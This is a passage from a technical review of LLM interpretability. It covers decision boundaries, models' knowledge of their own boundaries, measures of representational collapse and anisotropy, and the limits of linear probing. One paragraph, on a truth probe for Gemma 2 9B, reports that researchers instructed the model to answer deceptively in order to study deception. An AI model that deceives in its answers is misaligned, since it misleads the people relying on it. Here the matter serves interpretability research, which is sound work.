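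The maps also changed with details that should not matter. Shuffling the same 32 examples moved the boundary, and so did swapping the label names "Foo" and "Bar". Storing the weights of Llama-2-7B in 4 bits instead of 8 changed the predicted label in areas where the model had given both labels a probability near 50 percent. Zhao and colleagues judged the smoothness of the maps by eye and did not measure it.

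Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, repeated the exercise with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on twenty tasks, including circles, spirals and checkerboards. Each task had 60 examples and a 20 by 20 grid. The model's labels matched those of a Gaussian process, a standard method that gives nearby points similar labels, on 91.6 percent of cells, and those of a rule that copies the label of the nearest example on 91.0 percent. The methods that best matched Qwen3-235B were also based on distance.

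The newer maps are orderly enough that a simple rule predicts most of them. But Garnelo and Czarnecki took a majority vote over repeated runs, which removes some raggedness, and copying the nearest example itself produces jagged edges when the data are noisy. The remaining disagreements between the rule and the maps were mostly near the boundaries.

The order also disappears as the table gets wider. When Garnelo and Czarnecki varied the number of columns in eleven datasets, Claude was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as columns were added. With 16 or more columns, Claude usually did no better than always guessing the most common label. None of 252 standard classifiers matched more than 64.8 percent of Claude's predictions on the full datasets. A two-dimensional map is therefore a poor guide to how a model separates inputs with many features.

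### Does the raggedness come from the model or from its tokens?

A language model receives numbers as text. Some tokenizers make each digit a token, and others group up to three digits, so 64 and 65 may be two unrelated entries in the vocabulary. That alone could make a boundary ragged. *Scalable In-Context Learning on Tabular Data via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) suggests three-digit tokens as a reason for Llama 3's weaker results on tables, but does not test this. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that the spacing of hidden states warps where numbers gain a digit, as between 9 and 10. The model's decision also differs more between two numbers on either side of such a point than between two equally distant numbers on the same side.

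However, the tokenizer can't be the whole explanation. Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits and Llama 3 does not, yet Zhao and colleagues found ragged maps for both. Nearly all the numbers in their sample prompt have two digits, so the jump from 9 to 10 can't account for islands in the middle of the grid.

The fine-tuning experiments are more informative. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama models on 1,000 small classification tasks. Training only the output layer left the boundaries ragged, but training the attention layers or the token embeddings made them smoother. The models still received the numbers as the same tokens, so the tokens do not force the boundaries to be ragged. The improvement also carried over from tasks with straight boundaries to tasks with curved boundaries and tasks with three or four labels.

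Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MoMaTune*, give a measurement that fits this account. Adding one to the first decimal of 0.4271 changes the number a thousand times as much as adding one to the fourth. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the first edit moved the average final hidden state only 2.08 times as far as the second. After the model had practised predicting the next token in numerical records, with the same tokenizer, the ratio was 17.82. (Nothing requires it to reach a thousand.)

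Garnelo and Czarnecki also tested the role of tokens by rounding all numbers to one, four or eight decimals, and found no effect on accuracy. This rules out long strings of digits as the cause of their model's failures on wide tables, but they didn't measure whether rounding changed the shape of the boundary. The evidence as a whole suggests that raggedness comes mainly from how a model has learned to process digits, and that training can change it. A decisive test would train the same model with two tokenizers and compare the maps.

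### Asking a model where its boundary lies

Asking the model where its boundary lies would take much less work. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works. They built three small datasets about income, house prices and heart disease. Each had two to four features and between 1,600 and 1,936 entries, covering every combination of values. A model first classified every entry, for example predicting whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000, which gave the researchers the model's complete boundary. They then asked the model to change each entry so that its own prediction would flip, and submitted the edited entry to it in a fresh conversation.

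The seven models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3. When asked only for a change that would flip the prediction, they usually succeeded, but with a much larger change than needed. For example, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46 percent of the time when a house had to become expensive. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little to cross the boundary. On the income data, the average share of successful flips fell from 97 to 36 percent.

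The table gives the results for o3. Overshoot is how much further than necessary the successful edits went, on a scale where 1 is the span of the whole dataset.

| Request to o3 | Measure | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change that flips the prediction | Overshoot | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| | Smallest flip found | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Smallest change that flips it | Overshoot | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
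| | Smallest flip found | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

Mayne and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the failures. They ruled out a boundary that shifted between conversations by putting the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 wordings, where 91.4 percent of its failed edits failed under all of them. They ruled out an inability to compare distances by showing that o3 picked the closest of four candidates in all 1,000 trials. In 30 written reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own response to an edit. Instructing it to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent.

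Later work reports more favourable results, partly because the tests are less demanding. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences. The share of edits that flipped the prediction rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. But free text has no complete list of alternatives, so they could measure how close an edit was to the original but not how close it was to the boundary. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) finds that a model's explanations help an observer predict its answers to similar questions, though an explanation can do this without locating the boundary.

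A model's stated rule can also be wrong when its predictions are right. Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude Opus 4.6 to describe the rule it had used on each of their twenty grids. In four cases, the predictions largely matched the true pattern but the rule described a different boundary. In ten others, neither the predictions nor the rule matched the true pattern.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary requests instead of grids. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. Comparing error rates for two actual prompts doesn't require an exact tie or any points between the prompts.

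Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved, including on kinds of prompts absent from the training. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on the other's data, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. The skill evidently came from the examples, not from special access to their own workings. The team also gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that translate a model's hidden states into readable descriptions. None of the tools made its predictions of an edit's effect better than those it made from the conversation alone.

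## The case for measuring collapse, and how it is measured

A decision boundary concerns one state or prompt and what lies next to it, whereas collapse concerns how much a whole set of states differ from each other. Researchers use "collapse" to mean at least five things, which differ mainly in which states are compared.

| Kind of collapse | What becomes alike | Set of points |
|---|---|---|
| Rank collapse | The directions of the hidden states | All tokens of one sequence, followed from layer to layer |
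| Last-token collapse | The final hidden states of two different prompts | Pairs of prompts, as the prompts get longer |
| Neural collapse | States of the same class, which gather at their class mean while the means stay evenly apart | Examples grouped by class, late in training |
| Anisotropy | The directions of states that have nothing obvious in common | Tokens drawn at random from many texts, at one layer |
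| Loss of dimensions during training | States in all but a few directions, along which they still differ | The same texts, run through successive saved versions of a model |

Not all of these are faults. In neural collapse, for instance, the classes become easier to separate.

Tokarchuk, Nachesa and colleagues (2026) also distinguish complete collapse from dimensional collapse in *Representation Collapse in Machine Translation Through the Lens of Angular Dispersion*. In complete collapse, every vector ends up at the same point, and the model visibly stops working. In dimensional collapse, the vectors still differ, but only within a few dimensions, and this may not show up in the training loss.

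### Why alike states might matter

Later layers can distinguish two prompts only if the states they receive for those prompts differ in at least one position. If the states differ only slightly, a later layer needs large weights to magnify the difference, and rounding may erase it first.

*Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to learning. If a new task requires the model to separate examples along a direction in which its states barely vary, training must either make large updates to create the difference or reuse a direction that already serves other tasks, which may harm those tasks. Liu and colleagues put one model through four further stages of training, the last on safety. Its effective rank fell from 74 to 58 percent of the available dimensions, and its score on a new task, after a fixed amount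 of training on it, fell from 71.0 to 60.7. However, five checkpoints from one sequence aren't enough to separate the effect of rank from that of anything else that changes steadily with more training.

The translation study comes closer to testing cause, because Tokarchuk and colleagues changed the geometry on purpose. They trained English–German models with an added penalty that pushes vectors apart. Without the penalty, the English-to-German model scored zero on tokens with a frequency below 100. Applying the penalty to the output vocabulary vectors clearly improved its score on these tokens and its translations overall, even though the decoder's final hidden states became less diverse on all three of the study's measures. "Less collapse" is therefore too vague a goal unless we specify which vectors should spread out.

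### Cosines, and what centring does to them

The simplest measure is the mean cosine over all pairs of $N$ states:

$$\bar c = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(h_i,h_j).$$

There is no need to visit every pair. Scale each state to length one and let $M$ be the average of the results. Then

$$\bar c = \frac{N\|M\|^2-1}{N-1},$$

which is close to $\|M\|^2$ when $N$ is large. The mean cosine therefore measures how strongly the states share an average direction. Spherical variance, $1-\|M\|$, which Tokarchuk and colleagues also use, carries the same information.

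When vectors share a large mean, their cosine can be close to 1 even if they differ in other ways. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. The difference between the two vectors stays the same, but the cosine changes because raw cosine measures the angle from the origin and centred cosine measures it from the mean.

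Centring makes individual cosines more informative but makes their average useless as a measure of collapse. When $N$ centred states have equal lengths, their mean cosine is $-1/(N-1)$ however they are arranged. For example, a thousand points, half at (5, 0) and half at (−5, 0), have a mean cosine of about zero even though they all lie on one line. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in *IsoScore* against earlier work that had subtracted the mean and then reported that the states were evenly spread.

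### Measures of the spectrum

The remaining measures use the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \dots \geq \lambda_d$ of the covariance matrix. Each principal axis's share of the variance is $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j \lambda_j$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of the centred data are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, and each one's share of their sum is $q_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j \sigma_j$. The table gives five measures for two centred clouds in four dimensions, one with eigenvalues (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and one with four equal eigenvalues.

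| Measure | Formula | One long axis | Four equal axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$ | 1.18 | 4 |
| RankMe | $\exp(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i)$ | 2.23 | 4 |
| Participation ratio (PR) | $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2/\sum_i \lambda_i^2$ | 1.06 | 4 |
| Matrix entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ | 0.17 | 1.39 |
| IsoScore | $(\mathrm{PR}-1)/(d-1)$ | 0.02 | 1 |

Effective rank and RankMe often go by the same name and use the same formula, but effective rank applies it to variances and RankMe to singular values. On the first cloud, RankMe is nearly twice effective rank. The longest axis has 97 times the variance of each of the others but a singular value only 9.8 times as large, so RankMe gives the short axes more weight. A reader who sees "effective rank 2.2" needs to know which version the researchers computed.

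Effective rank and participation ratio are both exponentials of Rényi entropies, a family of measures of how evenly a quantity is shared out. Effective rank uses order 1 and participation ratio uses order 2, which puts more weight on the largest axes. Liu and colleagues report both because a change in many small axes moves the effective rank more.

To define IsoScore, Rudman and colleagues rescale the list of variances to a length of $\sqrt d$, measure its distance from a list of ones, and convert this distance into an estimated number of dimensions. Multiplying out their formula shows that this number is exactly the participation ratio. IsoScore thus puts an older measure on a scale from 0 to 1, which helps in comparing models of different widths but adds no information.

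Researchers usually compute matrix entropy from the uncentred data matrix $X$, using $p_j = \sigma_j^2/\|X\|_F^2$, where the denominator is the sum of all squared entries. A mean shared by the vectors therefore counts as another long axis.

The spectral decay exponent $\alpha$ describes how fast the eigenvalues fall, assuming that $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. With 1,000 eigenvalues, an exponent of 1 gives a participation ratio of 34, and an exponent of 2 gives 2.5. Real spectra follow this power law only over part of their range, so the fitted exponent depends on which part the researchers choose.

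### A few very large numbers

Suppose states have 1,000 coordinates, of which 999 vary independently around zero with a variance of one and the last is always 30. Two such states typically have a cosine of about 0.47, although they share only that constant. Real models have such coordinates. Rudman and colleagues found that the entries of GPT-2's mean vector ranged from −32 to 198.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that between one and five coordinates accounted for most of the variation in cosine similarity in the models of that time. Removing a single coordinate often completely changed which pairs of tokens looked similar. The models' behaviour depended far less on these coordinates. To correct for this, the paper proposes standardising each coordinate before computing cosine similarity, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

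How much standardising matters depends on the text. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compares one set of cosines from LLaMA2 before and after standardising. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.96 for natural English sentences, but only 0.65 for neutral sentences that give little context.

One very long vector can distort a measurement just as badly as one large coordinate. In many models the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text, grows in the middle layers to hundreds or thousands of times the length of the others. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove what this does to the matrix entropy of a prompt. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's state, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and $\alpha$ a number from 0 to 1 for how closely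 the others align with it. (Neither $M$ nor $\alpha$ has its earlier meaning here.) The largest singular value then satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R .$$

The bound holds because the first token's own direction captures $M + \alpha R$ of the squared length, and no direction can capture more than $\sigma_1^2$. If the first of 500 tokens is 100 times as long as each of the others, a single direction captures at least 95 percent of the total squared length, even if the other 499 tokens point in many different directions.

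In experiments on several models, the entropy dropped at the layers where the first token's vector grew. When the team blocked the source of this growth in LLaMA3 8B, the first layer's feed-forward contribution to that token, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The long first-token vector therefore causes the extreme drop, which someone looking only at the entropy curve might mistake for compression of the whole text. Measuring again without the first token is a direct way to check whether the other tokens also become more alike.

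### Distance, direction and the metric-choice study

Vectors also grow longer from layer to layer. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports an average growth of about 4.5 percent per layer in GPT2-XL, or roughly eightfold over its 48 layers. Two states of length $r$ with cosine similarity $c$ are $r\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ apart, so if their directions stay the same, the distance between them also grows eightfold.

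Earlier theoretical work showed that decoder-only transformers almost surely give different prompts different hidden states. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tests whether these states also move apart through the layers, using meaningful prompts, unrelated prompts and strings of random tokens. Straight-line distances generally grew with depth for all three, mostly because the hidden-state vectors all became longer, so the growth was largely independent of whether the prompts meant anything. Centred cosine distance revealed differences in meaning and topic.

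The random-token prompts make the result persuasive, because without them the growing distances could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model gradually separates meanings. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports results that fit the same explanation. Distances grew over the layers, but the mean cosine between the last states of different prompts hardly changed, staying around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and 0.8 in a Pythia model.

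The centred cosine between two prompts depends on the other prompts in the collection. Two recipes look alike in a collection that also contains legal texts, because the mean lies between the topics. In a collection of only recipes, the same pair may point in opposite directions from the mean. Because the measure recovers topics relative to the chosen set of prompts, another laboratory needs that set to reproduce the numbers.

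Vector length can carry useful information. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) uses the movement of hidden states between tokens and layers to predict whether a model's answer is correct. For the Qwen3 reasoning models, straight-line distance worked much better than cosine, whose token-to-token version often did worse than chance. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, cosine sometimes worked as well or better.

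Removing dominant directions can even change how sentence pairs rank by similarity. For *Meaning Contracts*, Godoy Ortiz (2026) wrote 1,200 sentences in five languages around 40 properties such as "hot", and compared their representations in four models with roughly 3 to 5 billion parameters. Under raw cosine, almost no layer placed all pairs with the same property closest, pairs from the same domain next and unrelated pairs last. Removing five to eight dominant directions, which mostly encode things such as the language of the sentence, produced this order in 19 to 76 percent of layers, depending on the model. It also improved matching across languages. Halfway through Llama 3.2 3B, the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour in another language had the same property rose from 23 to 61 percent, where chance is 2.5 percent.

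Mahalanobis distance, which divides the difference along each principal axis by the spread along that axis, gave a different order. Literal translations were closest, but free paraphrases of one property were farther apart than sentences from different domains. "The object is hot" and "It has a very high temperature" would be one such pair of paraphrases. This happens because dividing by the spread shrinks differences in topic, which lie along axes with a large spread, and magnifies differences in wording, which lie along axes with a small spread. Both orders are valid, so a claim that two sentences are "close in meaning" needs to specify the distance used.

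### How many points, and which ones

A small sample makes states appear to vary in fewer dimensions than they do. Sixteen points span at most 15 dimensions around their mean. If states varied equally in all 2,560 dimensions, the participation ratio of 16 samples would still be about 15, and 2,560 samples would give only about 1,280. Godoy Ortiz had 16 sentences per group, and so uses the participation ratio only to rank groups of equal size. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) offers a version of the participation ratio that corrects this bias. Rudman and colleagues advise using orders of magnitude more points than dimensions.

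The choice of tokens matters as much as their number. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* cites a study by Viswanathan and colleagues in which the cosine between tokens of the same prompt rose with depth in Llama, unlike the flat cosines between prompts. Attention mixes information among tokens of one prompt, so some rise is expected. Whether the model's representations become more alike with depth therefore depends on which tokens are compared.

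Researchers also obtain a word's hidden state in different ways. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares the similarities between hidden states of nouns with the associations that models make in word tasks. The match was best in early to middle layers when prompts focused on a word's meaning, and in later layers when the researchers averaged a word's states over many natural sentences. A claim that meaning is found at a certain depth may therefore partly reflect how the states were extracted.

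### Is anisotropy built into transformers?

The oldest explanation for collapse, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2019, is based on rare tokens. At each step, training raises the score of the token that occurred and lowers the scores of all others. A rare token is almost never the one that occurred, so its vector drifts away from the typical hidden state in much the same direction each time. Biś and colleagues developed this idea to explain a drift that all the vectors share.

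Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested whether rare tokens explain anisotropy in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*. They used models that read characters or bytes, which should suffer much less from rare tokens. All of these models had a clearly raised mean cosine similarity in at least one layer, and those that also predicted characters or bytes seemed to have the highest values. Speech models had a mean of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most vision transformers were also anisotropic, while most convolutional vision networks, which don't use attention, were not.

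Their alternative explanation is that a shared direction helps attention concentrate on a few tokens. This concentration requires large products between the query and key vectors that a head compares, and a common drift makes those products larger. When Godey and colleagues added a shared vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer block, its attention became sharper. During the training of a BERT model, queries and keys drifted along common lines while attention sharpened. But two of the vision transformers, MiT and ViT, had little anisotropy, so attention does not force anisotropy to occur and "inherent" is too strong a description.

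Machina and Mercer replied in the same year with *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, which found the Pythia models less anisotropic than others. But in the measurement across prompts described above, a Pythia model was far more anisotropic than the Llama and Mistral models. Evidently, measuring different points or models of a different size can reverse such a ranking.

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, return to token frequency and propose a feedback loop. In their theory, frequent tokens stay close to a fixed point, so the states around them look like a thin, flat sheet. Early training mostly strengthens the directions within that sheet, making them even more dominant. In Pythia and SmolLM2 models, embeddings of frequent tokens did move less during training (a correlation of about −0.5), but the correlation was −0.2 in one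 EuroBERT model and 0.1 in another.

The team then examined gradients, the signals by which training changes the weights, in ten models. Early in training, the gradients were usually much stronger along the main directions of the hidden states than along others. In the middle layer of EuroBERT-610m, the ratio between the two was 21 early in training and 2.3 late. Part of this result follows from how gradients are calculated. A linear layer's gradient is a sum of products between its inputs and an error signal, so it tends to be larger in directions where the inputs vary more. The experiment supports the first half of the loop but does not show that the loop causes anisotropy.

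The most informative comparison is between transformers and models without attention. State-space models such as Mamba keep a running summary of bounded size instead of looking back at each earlier token. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared them with transformers of equal size that use the same tokenizer, on about 500,000 hidden states per layer. RankMe was higher in the state-space models in all but the last layers, and the top principal direction accounted for much less of the variance. The values were nearly the same across five text samples. In Jamba2, which combines both designs, each attention layer lowered RankMe and strengthened the top direction, and the Mamba layers that followed gradually reversed the change.

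Jamba2 is good evidence that rare tokens are not the whole cause, because both kinds of layer share one vocabulary and one training run. Still, much of the difference between the layers could come from the first token of each text, whose vector is very long. The sample came from 1,500 texts, so first tokens would make up about 0.3 percent of it. If their vectors were 100 times as long as the others and pointed the same way, they would produce about 97 percent of the variance. Repeating the comparison without first tokens would show whether attention pulls all vectors towards one direction or makes a few of them very long.

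Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also tested whether the narrower cloud of hidden states carries less information. They compressed individual hidden states through a bottleneck, put the reconstructions back into the model, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. At equal bottleneck widths, the changes were similar for transformers and state-space models in every layer except the last state-space layer. Probes for facts such as a person's occupation also needed similar numbers of dimensions in both. A dominant direction in the spectrum therefore did not mean that the model had less information to use, which is the inference that makes anisotropy look alarming.

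### A protocol for measurements that others can interpret

Most of the disagreements above come from choices that a paper can state in a few lines.

1. Name the texts, the layer and the token positions, and say whether the first token is included. Keep the texts fixed when comparing checkpoints, as Liu and colleagues do with 12,000 prompts and responses.
2. Print the formula. Say whether it uses eigenvalues or singular values, and whether the data are centred or standardised.
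3. Give the number of points next to the number of dimensions, and repeat the calculation with half the points. If the value moves much, the sample is too small.
4. Report the result with and without the largest coordinates and the top principal direction, and say how many of each were removed.
5. Run the same measurement on random-token prompts and on an untrained copy of the model.
6. Record the loss or the logit margin on the same texts, so that readers can see whether the output changed along with the geometry.

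## The case against reading computation from activations alone

The measures of collapse describe a cloud of hidden states without using information about what later layers do with it. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from Apollo Research, objects to this kind of analysis. It mainly criticizes methods that break hidden states into parts, such as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds a cloud's principal axes, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called "features", from a long list called a dictionary.

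The Apollo researchers suggest a definition for each of their two kinds of feature. The features of the activations are those that describe a layer's hidden states in the fewest bits. The features of the model are those that give the simplest diagram of the whole computation, with a node for each feature and an arrow wherever one feature helps to compute another. A method that uses only one layer's activations can aim for the shortest description, but it has no information about the arrows.

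### Four ways to find the wrong features

The simplest example is the curve described earlier, which the data follow but the network doesn't use. Text reflects more regularities of the world than a finite model can learn to use, and many of the unused ones remain in its hidden states.

A model may also use a curve but divide it differently than an SAE does. Suppose the curve winds through ten dimensions and an SAE covers it with 500 features, one for each short segment. The later layers might use 100 directions that are coarse along most of the curve and very fine along a few stretches that matter for the task. The SAE would describe the data well, but its features would not be the ones the model uses. An SAE's features also depend heavily on the texts used to train it.

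The third example has four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Suppose later layers read colour and shape separately, so that each object has two active features, such as "blue" and "square". An SAE is trained to use as few active features as possible for each state, so it instead learns one feature for each combination, such as "blue square". The activations alone do not show that the later layers treat colour and shape separately.

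In the last example, a network has to compute $x^2$ from $x$. Ten hidden units each compute a bent line, and the output weights combine these lines to approximate the curve. The hidden layer has ten dimensions, but only the direction of the output weights affects the result, and the other nine are by-products.

The same thing happens in a network small enough to check by hand. Let two hidden units compute $a_1=\max(x,0)$ and $a_2=\max(-x,0)$, and let the output be $a_1+a_2$, which equals $|x|$. Only the position along the direction (1, 1) affects the output. If $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the variance is 1/24 along (1, 1) and 1/6 along (1, −1), so PCA ranks (1, −1) first even though moving along it doesn't change the output. A linear probe could also recover $x$ exactly, as $a_1-a_2$, including its sign, which doesn't affect the output.

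### What a probe's accuracy means

A probe's hyperplane is a boundary added by the researcher, and crossing it changes the probe's label but may not change the model's output. The boundaries at the output layer come from the model's own weights, so crossing one changes the top token.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether statements are true with 94 percent accuracy from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, and concludes that the model determines truth in its early to middle layers. The accuracy shows only that a linear classifier can distinguish the layer 12 states for true statements from those for false ones. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property of being true, and later layers may never use that property.

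*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that failed to use information a probe could read from its activations. When the model picked the wrong one of about 50 candidates, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right one 73.9 percent of the time. The unembedding matrix is also a linear readout of nearly the same vector, but it scored a different answer higher.

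A probe's failure is hard to interpret too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones, so a property may be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in image models that count objects, some middle-layer states affected the answer although probes could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, probes could easily read the count from the states of the same objects, but those states had no effect on the answer.

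### Random labels as a control

A probe can also succeed by memorising words. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave every word a random part of speech from a list of 45, so that "ran" might always count as an adverb. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and remembering its label. The paper's measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

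On hidden states from ELMo, an older recurrent language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real part-of-speech labels and 71.2 percent on random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the random-label control showed that the second could memorise much more. The control also changed the comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on real labels than its second, 97.2 against 96.6 percent, but the second had higher selectivity (the gap between real and random accuracy), 31.4 points against 26.0.

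Some recent controls are easier to pass. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trains probes on 13 models, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-27B, to sort prompts into three classes according to the evidence they contain. The probes were 69 to 91 percent accurate with the real labels and about 33 percent accurate, the level expected by chance, with shuffled labels. But shuffling breaks every link between examples and labels, so any probe should fall to chance on new examples, even one that relies on a property merely correlated with the evidence class. The control can therefore catch a mistake in the evaluation, but it cannot establish what the probe detects.

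*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a better-targeted control. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 real probes beat the control, so position can't fully explain their performance. Their average lead was 0.28 with the Llama model and 0.26 with the Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

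### Removing what the probe found

Random labels can be used to test a probe, but not to test whether the model uses the property the probe detects. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing a property from the last hidden states of BERT and measuring how well BERT still predicted words. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none did better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

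| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (fine-grained) | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries well above the roughly 59 percent accuracy of guessing, yet removing the boundary information did no harm. The table covers words that BERT could see. When the words were hidden, as they are in BERT's training, removing phrase starts and ends lowered its score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.085), though six properties are too few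 to rule out a moderate correlation.

Many researchers use a shorter test and delete only the direction a probe has found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, explains why this test fails. Suppose a hidden state holds the same value twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ just as well from the second coordinate.

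Jiang tested this on small models that tracked simple quantities, such as how deeply brackets are nested. After the deletion, new probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Deleting directions until no linear probe worked reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71 and 89 percent, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3 percent. In one case, deleting a single direction had reduced accuracy by only 0.02 percent, which would have suggested that the model didn't need the information. Sceptics of probing should therefore also be careful with evidence from deleting single directions. Even the full procedure removes only information that a linear probe can find.

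In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B. They had instructed the model to answer deceptively when judging statements "True" or "False". They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the gap between the two answers' logits. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

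Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many the team removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. This comparison favours the shared features, because the team had chosen them partly for their effect on the answer. The gap narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 percent when the team ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other.

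Another of the team's results limits the sceptical conclusion. They chose 16 features by combining alignment with how active each feature was, without using the model's answers. Removing these features flipped 17.6 percent of answers, compared with 6.1 percent for 16 features chosen by alignment alone. The probe's weights were a poor guide to which features mattered, but adding information from the activations improved the selection considerably.

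The gap between what can be read from activations and what the model uses also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds that the category a word belongs to is linearly readable in four models. The directions that carried this information influenced the predicted word fairly strongly in two Llama models, but often only weakly in Qwen3 14B.

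### What separability theory predicts

Geometry does determine how well a new linear readout would work. *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) studied a classifier that averages the examples of each of two concepts and assigns a new item to the nearer average. The classifier was tested on an image network's representations of 1,000 concepts that the network had not been trained on. It distinguished pairs of these concepts with 92.0 percent accuracy from one example of each and 98.6 percent from five. Accuracy was about 50 to 65 percent with raw pixels or an untrained network.

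Their theory treats the states for each concept as an ellipsoid. The predicted error on concept $a$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

$$\text{SNR}_a = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\|\Delta\|^2 + (R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1)/m}{\sqrt{1/(D_a m) + \|\Delta\cdot U_b\|^2/m + \|\Delta\cdot U_a\|^2}} .$$

Here $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the typical radii of the two ellipsoids, and $\Delta$ is the vector between their centres in units of $R_a$. $D_a$ is the effective number of dimensions over which the examples of $a$ spread, and $U_a$ and $U_b$ describe the directions of the spread. Errors become rarer when the centres are far apart and more common when the examples vary along the line between the centres. Examples from the larger ellipsoid are misclassified more often.

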